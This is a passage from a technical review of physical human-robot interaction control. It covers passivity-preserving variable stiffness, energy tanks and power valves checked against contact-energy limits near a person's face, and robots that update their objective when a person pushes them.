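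For an arm that people can redirect, a bigger problem is that the stiffness must be planned in advance. Panzirsch, Sierotowicz and colleagues (2022), in *Deflection-Domain Passivity Control of Variable Stiffnesses Based On Potential Energy Reference*, note that an operator's muscle tension may set the stiffness in real time, so there is no profile to check beforehand. *Passivity filters* address this by adjusting the requested stiffness while the robot runs. Bednarczyk, Omran and Bayle (2022), in *EMG-Based Variable Impedance Control With Passivity Guarantees for Collaborative Robotics*, used muscle signals to distinguish the operator's forces from those of the surroundings, and varied a collaborative robot's impedance while enforcing passivity. They report good performance in experiments. Mühlbauer and colleagues object that passivity filters treat each direction separately and assume a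 mass matrix without coupling between directions, whereas a real arm's motion in one direction affects the others.

### Paying for stiffness with damping

Mühlbauer and colleagues let the stiffness rise only as fast as damping removes energy at that moment:

$$\tfrac12\dot{K}e^2\le B\dot{e}^2$$

With the damping from the example above, an arm 5 centimetres from its target and moving at 0.1 m/s could stiffen by at most about 530 newtons per metre each second. At half that speed the limit is a quarter as high, and if someone holds the arm still away from its target, the limit is zero. Calculating the limit requires the arm's displacement, velocity and damping, but not its future stiffness profile.

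In one experiment, a lightweight arm was pressing against a hard obstacle when it received a command to increase its stiffness suddenly. The controller kept the stiffness low for about two seconds, then raised it gradually once the arm moved. Over ten repetitions, violations of passivity added an average of 0.015 joules per run, mostly because of sensor noise, compared with 1.75 joules when the stiffness changed without restriction. The 0.015 joules is below even the 0.028 joules that the tissue of a trapped face can absorb.

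The team also tested a version that shrinks the spring's effective stretch instead of limiting how fast the spring stiffens. This version preserves the ratio of stiffness between directions, but it can soften the arm in directions where no change was requested. The rate limit leaves those directions unchanged.

Panzirsch and colleagues let the spring stiffen as a person pushes the arm away and lower the stiffness on the way back. If the stiffness rises evenly from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre over a 5-centimetre push, the person does 0.92 joules of work but the spring ends up storing 1.25 joules. The controller returns only the 0.92 joules by lowering the stiffness to 200 along the same line. This method fails for a large increase while the arm is held still, when the person has supplied too little energy to cover it. The controller then has to cap the increase to keep the stiffness from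 dropping too far on the return.

### Lowering the virtual mass

Dinc and colleagues avoid slowing the stiffness change by altering the arm's virtual inertia. If the virtual mass $M$ can vary as well, the passivity condition for their controller becomes

$$\tfrac12\dot{M}\dot{e}^2+\tfrac12\dot{K}e^2-B\dot{e}^2\le 0$$

Decreasing the virtual mass makes the first term negative, which allows the stiffness to rise. An optimizer runs a thousand times a second and picks the rates of change for mass and stiffness that satisfy the inequality and are closest to the requested rates. The controller then resets the damping to its critical value.

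On a seven-joint Kinova arm, the applied stiffness followed a smooth profile between 400 and 600 newtons per metre while a person pushed the arm. A related version that allows coupling between directions also followed near-instant steps over the same range. An energy tank, a software account described in the next section, ran out after about 15 seconds of these steps, so its controller had to reduce the stiffness.

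The optimizer needs no stiffness profile in advance, but it needs an accurate model of the arm's dynamics and a measurement of the contact force. When somebody holds a displaced arm still, the terms that contain velocity are zero, so the optimizer can stiffen the arm in one direction only if it softens another at the same time. It would therefore not allow the 1 joule in the first example either.

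The settings allow the virtual mass to fall from 3 kilograms to 0.3. If the arm's real effective mass is 5.5 kilograms, its kinetic energy at the lower setting is about 18 times the amount in the controller's energy account. Force feedback makes the arm feel light in slow contact, but a collision leaves the controller little time to compensate for the real mass, so the speed limit must still be based on the real mass.

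### Energy from a new goal

None of these rules for changing gains automatically limits the energy from a moving target. Mühlbauer and colleagues count $f\dot{x}_r$ as a legitimate input, just like the work of a person's hand. In their obstacle experiment, the target moved further away for half a second while the arm could not follow, which stretched the spring without violating the passivity condition. Dinc and colleagues count only $F\dot{e}$, the hand's force times the arm's velocity relative to the plan, which leaves out $F\dot{x}_r$, the part of the exchange that comes from the plan's own motion. Their derivation also requires a smooth trajectory, so it does not cover a sudden jump in the target.

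Mühlbauer and colleagues' method can still handle a jump if the designer treats it as a change of springs. The controller fades out the spring attached to the old target, which adds no energy, and attaches a new spring with zero stiffness to the new target. The damping rule then limits how fast the new spring can stiffen, so the 10 joules do not appear all at once. In a test of this kind of start, the arm stayed still until a 10-newton push set it moving.

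This suits an arm that a person guides, but an arm that has to start moving by itself needs some initial energy. For another test, the team supplied 0.2 joules at no more than 0.3 watts. If all of that energy went into a 5.5-kilogram effective mass, the arm would reach 0.27 m/s, so even this small allowance would have to be lower near a face.

### Is passivity too strict?

The conditions that controllers use to enforce passivity can be stricter than passivity itself. For example, Muratore's rule raises a joint's stiffness with the square of its displacement. For one joint with a fixed target, this acts as a spring that gets harder to stretch and returns exactly the energy put into it. But during a slow push, $\tfrac12\dot{K}e^2$ can exceed the damping power, so a controller that only compares these two quantities would restrict a harmless change.

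Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ultimate Passivity*, argue that constant enforcement sacrifices too much performance, and propose to allow temporary violations. Let $E[k]$ be the energy balance at time step $k$, meaning the initial energy plus everything received since, less everything given out. Ordinary passivity requires it never to fall below zero. *Ultimate passivity* requires only that

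$$\min_k E[k]\ge-\alpha_t,\qquad \lim_{k\to\infty}E[k]\ge\alpha_s$$

for some non-negative constants $\alpha_t$ and $\alpha_s$. The system may overdraw its account by up to $\alpha_t$, provided that it eventually gets back to zero or above. Guo and colleagues' controller leaves the robot's normal behaviour alone until the balance reaches a chosen lower bound, then switches to heavy damping until it recovers to an upper bound.

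In one test, an operator repeatedly pushed a robot handle against a simulated wall with a stiffness of 7,000 newtons per metre. A conventional passivity controller softened the wall at almost every contact. With a lower energy bound of zero, the new controller intervened in only 4 of 27 contacts. It intervened twice in five seconds when the bound was −0.05 joules and once when it was −0.1 joules. In a test on a second device, with a bound of −2 joules, it did not intervene during three short episodes in which the operator tensed their arm, but it did during a longer fourth one.

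The theory assumes that the energy a person exchanges with the robot in each time step is bounded, but the person need not be passive, so it fits people who push a robot on purpose. It also assumes that the heavy damping can always restore the balance within a finite time, and its proof of long-run passivity has the damping stay on after a set number of switches. Connecting two ultimately passive systems does not guarantee an ultimately passive whole, so the theory lacks the main convenience of ordinary passivity. Guo and colleagues offer no fixed rule for choosing the bounds and suggest tuning them by experiment.

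When an arm is near a face, how far it may exceed its energy budget matters more than whether it later makes up the excess, because it could hit the person before then. The permitted excess of two joules is about 31 times the energy limit for a free collision between the Panda and a face. The correction itself can also be forceful. In the wall test, raising the controller's damping from 20 to 100 newton-seconds per metre shortened the correction from 0.29 to 0.02 seconds but increased its peak force from 12.9 to 83.9 newtons, more than the standard permits on a face.

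*Robust Semi-passive Velocity Field Control with Boundedness Guarantees for Safe Interaction* (2026) presents a controller that guarantees passivity only while kinetic energy is above a set level. Below that level, the controller may add energy to keep the task going. A designer could derive this level from a contact limit, although a person's push could still take the arm above it.

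## Budgeting the added energy with an energy tank

If an arm is allowed to stiffen only as fast as damping is removing energy, the energy that damping removed earlier doesn't count. The arm may have dissipated tens of joules while somebody guided it, but once it stops away from its target, it cannot stiffen at all. An *energy tank* records the dissipated energy so that the controller can use it later. The tank exists only in software. The motors still draw power from the electricity supply, but the tank's level limits how much work they can do on the arm.

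Califano and colleagues trace the energy tank to research on energy routing from 2004 and date the first tank to 2006. In *A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness* (2013), Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi applied it to changing stiffness. They wanted a robot to puncture tissue as a surgeon does, with a different stiffness for each layer the needle crosses. Their controller stays passive for any stiffness profile, so nobody has to check the profile in advance.

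### How the tank pays for a force

Suppose the software wants to push the arm with a force $w$ while the arm moves at velocity $v$ in the same direction. Califano and colleagues describe the tank by a single number $x_t$, which is not a position, and an energy $T$:

$$\dot{x}_t=u_t,\qquad y_t=\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_t},\qquad T=\tfrac12 x_t^2$$

The product of the tank's input $u_t$ and output $y_t$ is the power flowing into it. For one direction of motion, two equations connect the tank to the arm:

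$$u_c=\frac{w}{x_t}\,y_t,\qquad u_t=-\frac{w}{x_t}\,v$$

Here $u_c$ is the force the arm receives. Since $y_t$ equals $x_t$, the first equation reduces to $u_c=w$, so the arm gets exactly the force the software asked for. The second gives the change in the tank's balance:

$$\dot{T}=x_t u_t=-wv$$

The balance falls by the work the force does on the arm. When the force brakes the arm, $wv$ is negative and the balance rises.

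If $H$ is the energy of the arm and of any springs with fixed stiffness, $F$ the force of a person's hand and $D\ge 0$ the power lost to damping, then

$$\dot{H}+\dot{T}=(F+w)v-D-wv=Fv-D\le Fv$$

The arm and tank together never gain energy faster than the person supplies it, which is the condition for passivity.

The result does not depend on the force $w$, so the proof holds whether $w$ comes from a stiffening spring, a target that has jumped or a learned policy. This makes the tank a natural candidate for the fixed lower layer of a robot whose objective keeps changing. Researchers have already put tanks around learned policies.

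The equations divide by $x_t$, so they break down when the tank is empty. To avoid this, one design from 2018 set the tank's energy to $T=e^{x_t}$, which never reaches zero. Califano and colleagues show that this does not help. If a tank holding 1 joule supplies the energy for a constant force of 1 newton on a 1-kilogram mass that starts from rest, it has $1-t^2/2$ joules left after $t$ seconds and is empty after about 1.4 seconds. With the exponential formula, $x_t$ goes to minus infinity at that moment. The tank therefore needs an explicit rule for stopping the energy supply, whatever formula it uses.

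### Refilling, ceiling, floor and cut-off

The designer gives the tank an initial charge above a small floor $\varepsilon$. Its balance then follows

$$\dot{T}=\sigma Bv^2-\alpha wv$$

where $Bv^2$ is the power that damping removes from the arm. The switch $\sigma$ controls refilling. In the version by Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, it is 1 until the balance passes a ceiling $\bar{T}$ and 0 above that.

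The switch $\alpha$ multiplies the force. Califano and colleagues set it to

$$\alpha=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T\ge\varepsilon,\ \text{or if } T<\varepsilon \text{ and } \dot{T}>0\\ 0 & \text{if } T<\varepsilon \text{ and } \dot{T}\le 0\end{cases}$$

Below the floor, the controller can therefore apply a force only while the balance is rising.

The tank needs a ceiling because it can refill quickly. With a damping of 66 newton-seconds per metre, as in the previous section, an arm that a person guides at 0.1 m/s dissipates 0.66 watts, or about 40 joules in a minute. The arm could release all of this energy at once and still be passive, because the person did the work.

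### Paying for half a stiffness change

In the previous section's example, a person holds the arm 5 centimetres from its target while the software requests a rise in stiffness from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre, which costs 1 joule. If the tank holds 0.6 joules and its floor is 0.1, the controller can spend 0.5 joules. The permitted rise is

$$\Delta K=\frac{2(T-\varepsilon)}{e^2}=\frac{2\times 0.5}{0.05^2}=400\ \text{N/m}$$

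so the stiffness stops at 600 newtons per metre, half way to the requested value. The force on the hand rises to 30 newtons instead of 50. If the person then moves the arm at 0.1 m/s, damping earns another 0.5 joules in about 0.8 seconds, enough for the other half of the rise if the displacement is still 5 centimetres.

This calculation deducts energy from the tank when the stiffness changes. Talignani Landi, Ferraguti and colleagues (2017), in *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, do the same for changes in virtual mass. Before a change begins, they use a limit on the arm's speed to compute the most energy the change could require, and check that the tank can supply it without falling below its minimum level. For example, raising the virtual mass by 3 kilograms with a speed limit of 0.5 m/s could require up to 0.375 joules.

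The 2015 surgical controller by Ferraguti and colleagues instead splits the stiffness into a constant part and a variable part, and the tank supplies the energy for the work that the variable part does on the arm. In the example, the stiffness could rise to the full 1,000 newtons per metre without drawing energy from the tank while the hand holds the arm still. When the person lets go, the arm springs back and the tank starts to drain. Ignoring refills, the tank reaches its minimum level when the arm is 3.5 centimetres from the target, and the pull then drops from 35 newtons to 7. Talignani Landi and colleagues object that this method uses up energy even while the parameters are constant, so the arm needs heavier damping to keep the tank filled.

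Either way, the arm can end up with 0.75 joules, 0.25 from the person's push and 0.5 from the tank. Without damping, that energy would move an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms at 0.52 m/s, more than three times the speed limit for a free collision with a face.

### How much energy to put in

Passivity sets no limit on the tank's initial charge, as long as it is finite. A tank with 10 joules of usable energy satisfies the definition and could accelerate the same 5.5 kilograms to 1.9 m/s. Zanella and colleagues point out that a tank has no effect on the controller until it runs out, so a tank large enough never to run out serves only to prove passivity formally.

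The remedy is to derive the tank's charge from a contact limit. Zanella and colleagues describe a controller that starts with the safe energy and subtracts the energy already stored in the constant-stiffness springs. For a Panda arm near a face, the safe energy is 0.064 joules. A constant spring of 200 newtons per metre stretched by 2 centimetres stores 0.04 joules, which leaves 0.024 joules for the tank. At a stretch of about 2.5 centimetres, the spring stores all of the safe energy and leaves none for the tank.

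With such a small charge, the tank may run out before the arm has finished its task. The energy a task needs depends on the movements and forces involved, and Zanella and colleagues note that it is difficult to estimate in advance. Estimating it is even harder when a person can change the objective after the designer has sized the tank. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* presents a method, covered in a later section, that adjusts the tank's floor during operation to release more or less energy.

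Even a well-sized tank covers only the energy the controller adds. In the stiffness example, the person's push alone stored 0.25 joules, about four times the face limit. *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* connects tanks to both the controller and the point where the person and arm exchange energy, and adapts the controller's output to what it detects at either. The ISO/TS 15066 controller adds a damper that switches on only when a push would take the arm over its energy limit. The person then feels the arm resist, which may be unwelcome if the push was a correction.

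### Limiting power as well as energy

Califano and colleagues warn that a tank can release all its energy within a very short time. Shahriari, Johannsmeier and Haddadin (2018), in *Valve-based Virtual Energy Tanks*, introduced valves that also limit the power flowing out. Michel, Saveriano and Lee (2024), in *A Novel Safety-Aware Energy Tank Formulation Based on Control Barrier Functions*, write the basic valve as a second factor on the force:

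$$\alpha_P=\begin{cases}P_{\max}/P & \text{if } P>P_{\max}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad P=wv$$

In one test of a power limit, an arm pressing down with 10 newtons while sliding sideways lost contact with the surface because of a planning error. Without a tank, the arm accelerated until it hit the table. With 0.5 joules in the tank and a limit of 0.6 watts, it slowed to a smooth stop. At 10 newtons, the 0.6-watt limit takes effect once the arm moves faster than 0.06 m/s.

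A valve limits the rate at which energy arrives, so the arm can still accumulate it. At 0.6 watts and without damping, a 5.5-kilogram arm starting from rest would reach 0.064 joules in about 0.11 seconds. If damping acts on the arm and every driving force passes through the valve, the speed levels off where damping removes power as fast as the valve supplies it:

$$v\le\sqrt{P_{\max}/B}$$

With a damping of 66 newton-seconds per metre, the arm stays below 0.10 m/s, which would be acceptable even if the arm trapped a person's face. With a damping of 20, it could reach 0.17 m/s, which is too fast for a free collision.

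The right power limit also depends on the surroundings. Zanella and colleagues consider fixed limits too conservative in unstructured environments and cite a controller that adjusts its limit over successive trials. Such adjustment works best for tasks the robot repeats.

Neither the tank nor the valve limits the force of an arm that isn't moving. If the arm presses somebody's head against a wall, $v$ is zero, so $wv$ is zero however large $w$ becomes. The tank loses no energy and the valve stays open. A controller that has to prevent this also needs a limit on force, or on how far the target can move beyond the point of contact.

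### When the tank runs out

An empty tank can interrupt the task at a bad moment. The 2015 surgical system lets a surgeon take over from an autonomous robot by moving a handle. The handle and the robot are rarely aligned at that moment, so connecting them with a virtual spring would jerk both. Ferraguti and colleagues give the spring a rest length equal to the misalignment, so that it exerts no force at first. They then shorten the rest length to zero, which gently pulls the surgeon's hand towards alignment. The coupling exerts no force on the surgical tool until the remaining misalignment is small.

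Shortening the spring can add energy, so the handle and the robot each have a tank that supplies this energy. If a tank drops to its minimum level, the coupling force on that side drops to zero. On the robot's side, the surgeon would lose control of the tool during an emergency. To prevent this, a tank that runs low can signal the other to send energy. Ferraguti and colleagues add damping to refill the tanks only as a last resort, because the surgeon can feel it.

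A less drastic response to an empty tank is to cancel only the change in stiffness. The surgical robot's variable-stiffness controller does this by falling back to its constant stiffness. *Design of an Energy-Aware Cartesian Impedance Controller for Collaborative Disassembly* (2023) describes a controller that softens the arm when somebody interacts with it. If the tank is empty afterwards, the gains stay at their current values and the arm continues under ordinary impedance control. The robot keeps working, but it may be too soft to finish a job that needs more stiffness.

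Benzi and Secchi (2022), in *A Null-space based Approach for a Safe and Effective Human-Robot Collaboration*, refill the tank without adding damping that the person can feel. An arm with more joints than its task requires can move its elbow while its hand follows the intended path. When the tank runs low, their controller starts this spare motion, damps it and credits the dissipated energy to the tank. If the spare motion is zero when the tank reaches its minimum level, the controller has to damp the main motion instead.

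This method also weakens the guarantee. The motors drive the spare motion, and Benzi and Secchi's proof treats the motors' work as outside energy, like the work done by the person's hand. The tank can pass this energy to the hand-guided motion, so the proof no longer guarantees that the person receives at most the initial energy plus the energy they put in.

The person's work on the robot can also recharge the tank. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) describes an energy tank for tasks in which a person and a robot carry an object together, with a setting for the fraction of measured human work that recharges it. The default is zero, which is cautious because a hard push would otherwise give the controller more energy to use later. The tank accounts only for the force that moves the robot's hand from place to place, not for torques that turn the hand or move the spare joints.

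### Chatter and the second-order tank

Abrupt switching at the floor can make the arm *chatter*, meaning that the force turns on and off rapidly. Suppose the target of a 500 newton-per-metre spring jumps by 20 centimetres and the tank holds 0.5 joules above its floor. Ignoring damping, the arm has moved only 5 millimetres when the tank reaches its floor, but it is already moving at 0.43 m/s. The cut-off removes the spring's pull, but the arm keeps moving. If a damper of 66 newton-seconds per metre then brakes it and nothing refills the tank, the arm coasts for another 3.6 centimetres.

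If the damper refills the tank, its energy soon rises above the floor and the spring pulls again, which empties the tank within a step or so. The arm keeps moving at about 0.43 m/s while the spring's pull of nearly 100 newtons switches on and off, acting about 30 percent of the time at first. Because the 0.5 joules circulate between the arm and the tank, they limit the arm's energy at any moment but not how far it can travel.

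Tapering the force before the balance reaches the floor prevents these jumps. Michel and colleagues note that only a few researchers have added such a taper to the classical tank, and that it required complicated functions of both energy and power, with many settings to tune. Their own tank achieves the same effect with a second-order equation:

$$\ddot{s}=k_f(-P-\dot{s})$$

Here $s$ plays the role of the tank's balance and $\dot{s}$ the flow into it, which follows the requested flow $-P$ with a slight lag. The tank has to satisfy two conditions:

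$$\dot{s}+P_{\max}\ge 0,\qquad s-\varepsilon\ge 0$$

The first condition limits the power leaving the tank, and the second sets the floor on its energy. Their left-hand sides are *control barrier functions*, which are non-negative inside the safe set. The controller uses them to determine which commands will keep the system in that set, as a later section explains. Five hundred times a second, an optimizer chooses the flow that meets both conditions and is closest to the requested one, and the controller scales the force to match. Passivity requires $k_f$ to exceed $P_{\max}/\varepsilon$. With the paper's $k_f$ of 100 per second and a floor of 0.1 joules, the power limit would have to be below 10 watts.

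On a seven-joint KUKA arm whose stiffness was rising, a classical tank cut the force abruptly when its energy reached the minimum, while the new tank reduced it smoothly. Peak power was about twice as high with the classical tank. The designer still has to tune two constants that set how early the force starts to fall, and a later start makes the drop steeper.

Michel and colleagues also used the tank to keep the arm's kinetic energy below 0.5 joules. At each step of length $\Delta t$, they set the power limit to

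$$P_{\max}=\frac{E_{\max}-E}{\Delta t}$$

where $E$ is the arm's kinetic energy and $E_{\max}$ its limit. The energy stayed below 0.5 joules, but the power briefly exceeded its limit at a few points, because the method assumes that the limit is constant. This rule also does little to restrict power while the arm is slow. With steps of 2 milliseconds, an arm at rest has a limit of 250 watts.

Zanella and colleagues raise the related objection that the second-order tank cannot strictly enforce upper limits on both energy and power at the same time. This makes it difficult to show that a robot complies with ISO/TS 15066. The tank's two conditions also set no upper limit on its stored energy, so energy the arm returns while braking can build up.

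### Shared control without a tank

*Shared control* combines a person's guidance with one or more automatic controllers. In an April 2026 study of shared control, Mühlbauer and colleagues compared their own methods, which store no dissipated energy, with an energy tank and with *time-domain passivity control*, which tracks the energy balance and adds damping when the system generates energy. One of their methods is the rule from the previous section that lets stiffness rise only as fast as damping allows. The table shows how much energy violated passivity when the arm started up and when it pressed against a hard obstacle.

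| Method | Start-up (J) | Impact (J) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 1.75 |
| Energy tank | 0.036 | 1.17 |
| Time-domain passivity control | 0.033 | 1.01 |
| Mühlbauer and colleagues' methods | 0.002 | about 0.015 |

The tank's energy was limited to between 0.01 and 1 joule. Because the tank started with energy available, the controller applied the full stiffness at once and the arm moved off quickly. When a person later pulled the arm away from its target and the tank ran out, the spring chattered.

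The measure puts the tank at a disadvantage, because Mühlbauer and colleagues count a violation whenever the stored energy grows faster than the person and the moving target supply it at that moment. A tank causes this by design when it releases energy it saved earlier, so the 1.17 joules do not mean that it broke its own guarantee. They are still about 18 times the energy the Panda may carry into a free collision with a face. A smaller tank would probably have released less but run out sooner.

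The team's other method, which shrinks the spring's effective stretch, acts as if a lever connected the arm to the spring. With a scaling factor $d$ between 0 and 1, the spring stores $\tfrac12 d^2Ke^2$ and pulls with a force of $d^2Ke$. At each step, the controller chooses the next value of $d$ from

$$d_{k+1}^2=\frac{P_d\,\Delta t+\tfrac12 d_k^2K_ke^2}{\tfrac12 K_{k+1}e^2}$$

and caps it at 1, where $P_d$ is the damping power. The spring's energy after a change in stiffness is then at most its energy before the change plus what damping has just removed. If the stiffness jumps from 200 to 1,000 newtons per metre while a person holds the arm still, $P_d$ is zero and $d^2$ becomes 0.2. The hand still feels 10 newtons, as it did before the jump, compared with 30 newtons when the tank pays for half the change.

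Mühlbauer and colleagues also apply these methods to *arbitration*, the weighting of several controllers that pull on the arm at once. One virtual spring might pull a mug towards its old destination and another towards a new one, with the weights shifting as the person's intention becomes clearer. Multiplying a spring's force by a weight $S$ has the same effect as changing its stiffness from $K$ to $SK$. Suddenly giving the new destination's spring full weight adds as much energy as suddenly moving the target there. Each controller can therefore limit its own spring separately, and if each spring is passive, the combination is too.

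When the weights differ between directions, $SK$ can be an asymmetric matrix. Such a spring can add energy even at constant stiffness, because moving the arm around a closed loop can return more energy than it took. The controller scales down the asymmetric part so that the power it adds doesn't exceed the remaining damping power. In one test, the team allowed this part to add as much as 0.1 watts so that noise in the velocity measurement would not suppress it.

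### Should robots have to be passive?

The argument for requiring passivity is that the robot will touch things that are not known in advance. Califano and colleagues accept this argument but doubt that it should apply to every design. One of them, Stefano Stramigioli, had earlier helped prove that non-passive robots can become unstable on contact, so the dispute is partly within one research group.

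Califano and colleagues object that passivity has no connection to how well the robot performs its task, and that the distinction between passive and active surroundings may not matter much for a complex task. They also describe a circular pattern in some safety controllers. A designer adds a safety rule to limit a passive controller's energy or power, but the rule destroys passivity, so the designer adds a tank to restore it. They ask why an action already designed to be safe should need a tank, and they reject the common claim that safety requires passivity.

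Defenders can reply that limiting impact energy does not prevent oscillations during lasting contact. Zanella and colleagues, including Califano and Stramigioli, still call passivity desirable for contact with unknown surroundings. An arm that people hold and push needs both passivity and a limit on impact energy. The circular pattern is less of a problem if the safety rule and the tank protect against different dangers.

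The argument for requiring passivity is weakest when a task needs a steady supply of energy. A higher-level program, called a supervisor, then has to refill the tank according to rules written for that task, and Califano and colleagues concede that passivity no longer holds in this case. They suggest using tanks mainly to monitor energy and power, so that the controller can optimise performance within safe limits.

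When a robot's objective changes, letting a supervisor refill the tank can also undermine the layered design. If the upper layer can request energy with every new instruction, the energy that reaches the person again depends on that layer. A lower layer could instead refill the tank only while the total energy in the arm and tank stays below a contact limit, such as 0.064 joules near a face. The robot would no longer be passive, because it could deliver any amount of energy over a long task. But whatever the robot's objective, the arm could never carry more than the limit at any one time unless something else pushed it.

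## Letting a person change the robot's objective by pushing it

Rate limits and energy tanks restrict how much energy a change of objective can add. A person standing beside the arm can request such a change most directly by pushing the arm. The controller then has to estimate what the person wants from a few moments of contact, and act on that estimate while the person's hand is still on the arm.

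### Disturbance or correction

Most controllers treat a push as a disturbance. Losey and colleagues describe several standard responses: the arm can resist, yield like a spring, go limp so the person can move it freely, stop, or change the timing of its movement. None of these changes the objective, so the arm goes back to its original plan afterwards.

If the push is a correction, its force is evidence about the right objective. But an arm that learns from the push finishes the task on a path that nobody has checked, instead of returning to its original plan, which engineers could check in advance.

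### From a push to new weights

In Losey and colleagues' method, only the person knows the right feature weights. With $\theta$ for the weights and $\Phi(\xi)$ for the feature totals along a path $\xi$, the path's score is

$$R(\xi;\theta)=\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)$$

An ideal robot would keep a probability for every possible set of weights and use them all to plan. That calculation is too slow to run while the arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues have the robot keep only the most probable set. They also have it compare whole paths instead of single motor commands.

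The software first converts the push into a corrected path:

$$\xi_h=\xi_r+\mu A^{-1}U_h$$

Here $\xi_r$ is the robot's planned path and $\xi_h$ is the path the person seems to want. $U_h$ is the force of the push at the current moment and zero at all others, and $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix $A$ links each point to its neighbours, so pushing one point bends the whole path. With the $A$ used in the experiments, the shift shrinks linearly to zero at the start and the goal. A push that lowers the midpoint by 10 centimetres therefore lowers the path by 5 centimetres a quarter of the way along.

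Comparing the features of the two paths gives the new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

The update raises the weights of features that score higher on the corrected path and lowers the weights of those that score lower. This rule follows from the assumption that people push towards paths that have a high reward and stay close to the robot's own path. The constant $\alpha$ is larger when the initial weights are less certain. The update repeats at every time step during the push, and after each update the planner computes a new best path for the impedance controller to follow.

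### One push on the mug

Suppose the mug arm has two features, each scored from 0 to 1: how low it carries the mug and how level it keeps it. The weights are 0.1 for low and 0.8 for level. A person pushes the arm down but accidentally tips the mug a little. The planned path scores 0.3 for low and 0.9 for level, while the corrected path scores 0.6 and 0.8. With $\alpha=2$, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{low}}=0.1+2\,(0.6-0.3)=0.7,\qquad \theta_{\text{level}}=0.8+2\,(0.8-0.9)=0.6$$

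The person only wanted a lower path, but the weight on keeping the mug level has dropped by a quarter. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. They address it by updating only the weight of the feature that changed most, here the height, which leaves the weights at 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows how three possible paths score under each set of weights.

| Path | Low | Level | Original weights | Both updated | Only height updated |
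|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, mug level | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.75** | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Low, mug nearly level | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.97 | **1.13** |
| Lowest, mug tilted | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 | **0.99** | 1.11 |

Updating both weights makes the planner pick the lowest path, which tips the mug further than the person's hand did. If the robot updates only the height weight, the planner picks the low path that keeps the mug nearly level.

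### When the plan moves under the hand

The new plan also changes the force on the person's hand. Suppose the virtual spring has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the person holds the arm 5 centimetres below the old plan. The spring then stores 0.25 joules and pushes up with 10 newtons. If the new plan runs exactly through the arm's current position, the spring relaxes and the force disappears.

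If the update overshoots and the new plan runs 20 centimetres below the old one, the arm is suddenly 15 centimetres above its target. The spring now stores 2.25 joules, about 35 times what the Panda is allowed to carry into a free collision with a face. It pulls the arm down with 30 newtons, in the same direction as the person's push, so the push now speeds up the arm instead of resisting it.

The planner could avoid this by starting every new plan from the arm's current position, which would leave the spring unstretched whatever the weights. Losey and colleagues rejected this because the person would never feel any resistance, and so could not tell where the robot planned to go or whether it needed another push. Their planner instead recomputes the whole path from start to goal.

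These papers prove no limit on energy, force or speed when the plan changes. They rely on the impedance controller to keep the arm compliant, but the controller's passivity at fixed gains does not account for the energy added by moving its target. A designer who wants a guarantee has to connect the planner to the controller through a rate limit, an energy tank or a gradual switch from one spring to another.

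### Two user studies

Losey and colleagues tested the method on Kinova's JACO2, a seven-joint arm. In the first study, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, corrected the arm as it carried a cup. Depending on the task, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Each person tried each task twice with the learning controller and twice with an ordinary impedance controller. The experimenters chose the correct objective and showed participants the desired path beforehand.

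People used less force, spent less time pushing and got a path closer to the desired one with the learning controller than with the impedance controller (p < 0.0001 for each). On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 with the learning controller and 1.7 with the impedance controller. The scores for needing little correction were 5.1 and 1.25, respectively.

But the learning arm was no more predictable. Participants rated how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.7, against 4.9 for the impedance controller, a difference that was not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the arm sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode". This is a safety concern because people need to anticipate an arm's movements to keep their hands out of its way.

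The second study compared updating all the weights at once with updating one at a time. Twelve people corrected a robot arm in two tasks. In the first, the arm carried a cup too high, and in the second, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which update rule the robot used. When both features were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule produced weights closer to the correct ones. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height less well.

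On both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt they had less to undo. The force and time they needed did not differ significantly, and the quality of the executed path did not differ overall. Both studies recorded force as a measure of effort and did not compare it with a contact limit.

Later work considers other kinds of correction. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the timing of a person's intervention, and *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) uses changes people make to the surroundings. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examines how the robot's behaviour affects the corrections it receives.

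### Switching between stored tasks

Khoramshahi and Billard (2019), in *A Dynamical System Approach to Task-Adaptation in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, do without features and a planner. Their robot stores several complete tasks, and the person selects one by moving the arm the way that task would. Each task is a *dynamical system*, a function $f_i(x)$ that gives a velocity for every position $x$. The arm tries to follow a blend of them:

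$$\dot{x}_d=\sum_i b_i f_i(x),\qquad F_c=-D(\dot{x}-\dot{x}_d)$$

where $b_i$ is the robot's belief that the person wants task $i$. The beliefs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. $F_c$ is the controller's force and $D$ its damping.

This design limits both force and speed, though Khoramshahi and Billard do not spell this out. Since the beliefs add up to 1, the blended velocity can never exceed that of the fastest stored task at that position. If someone holds the arm still, it pushes with at most $D$ times that speed. At the damping of 100 newton-seconds per metre used in one of their experiments, a task speed of 0.25 m/s gives at most 25 newtons, however long the person holds on. If the controller compensates for the arm's dynamics as they assume, an arm that nobody is pushing also stays below the speed of the fastest task throughout a switch. The robot can therefore switch tasks without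 exceeding a contact speed limit if every stored task stays within it.

With two tasks, the belief in the first changes at the rate

$$\dot{b}_1=\varepsilon\left[(f_1-f_2)\cdot(\dot{x}-\dot{x}_d)+\left(b_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(|f_1|^2+|f_2|^2\right)\right]$$

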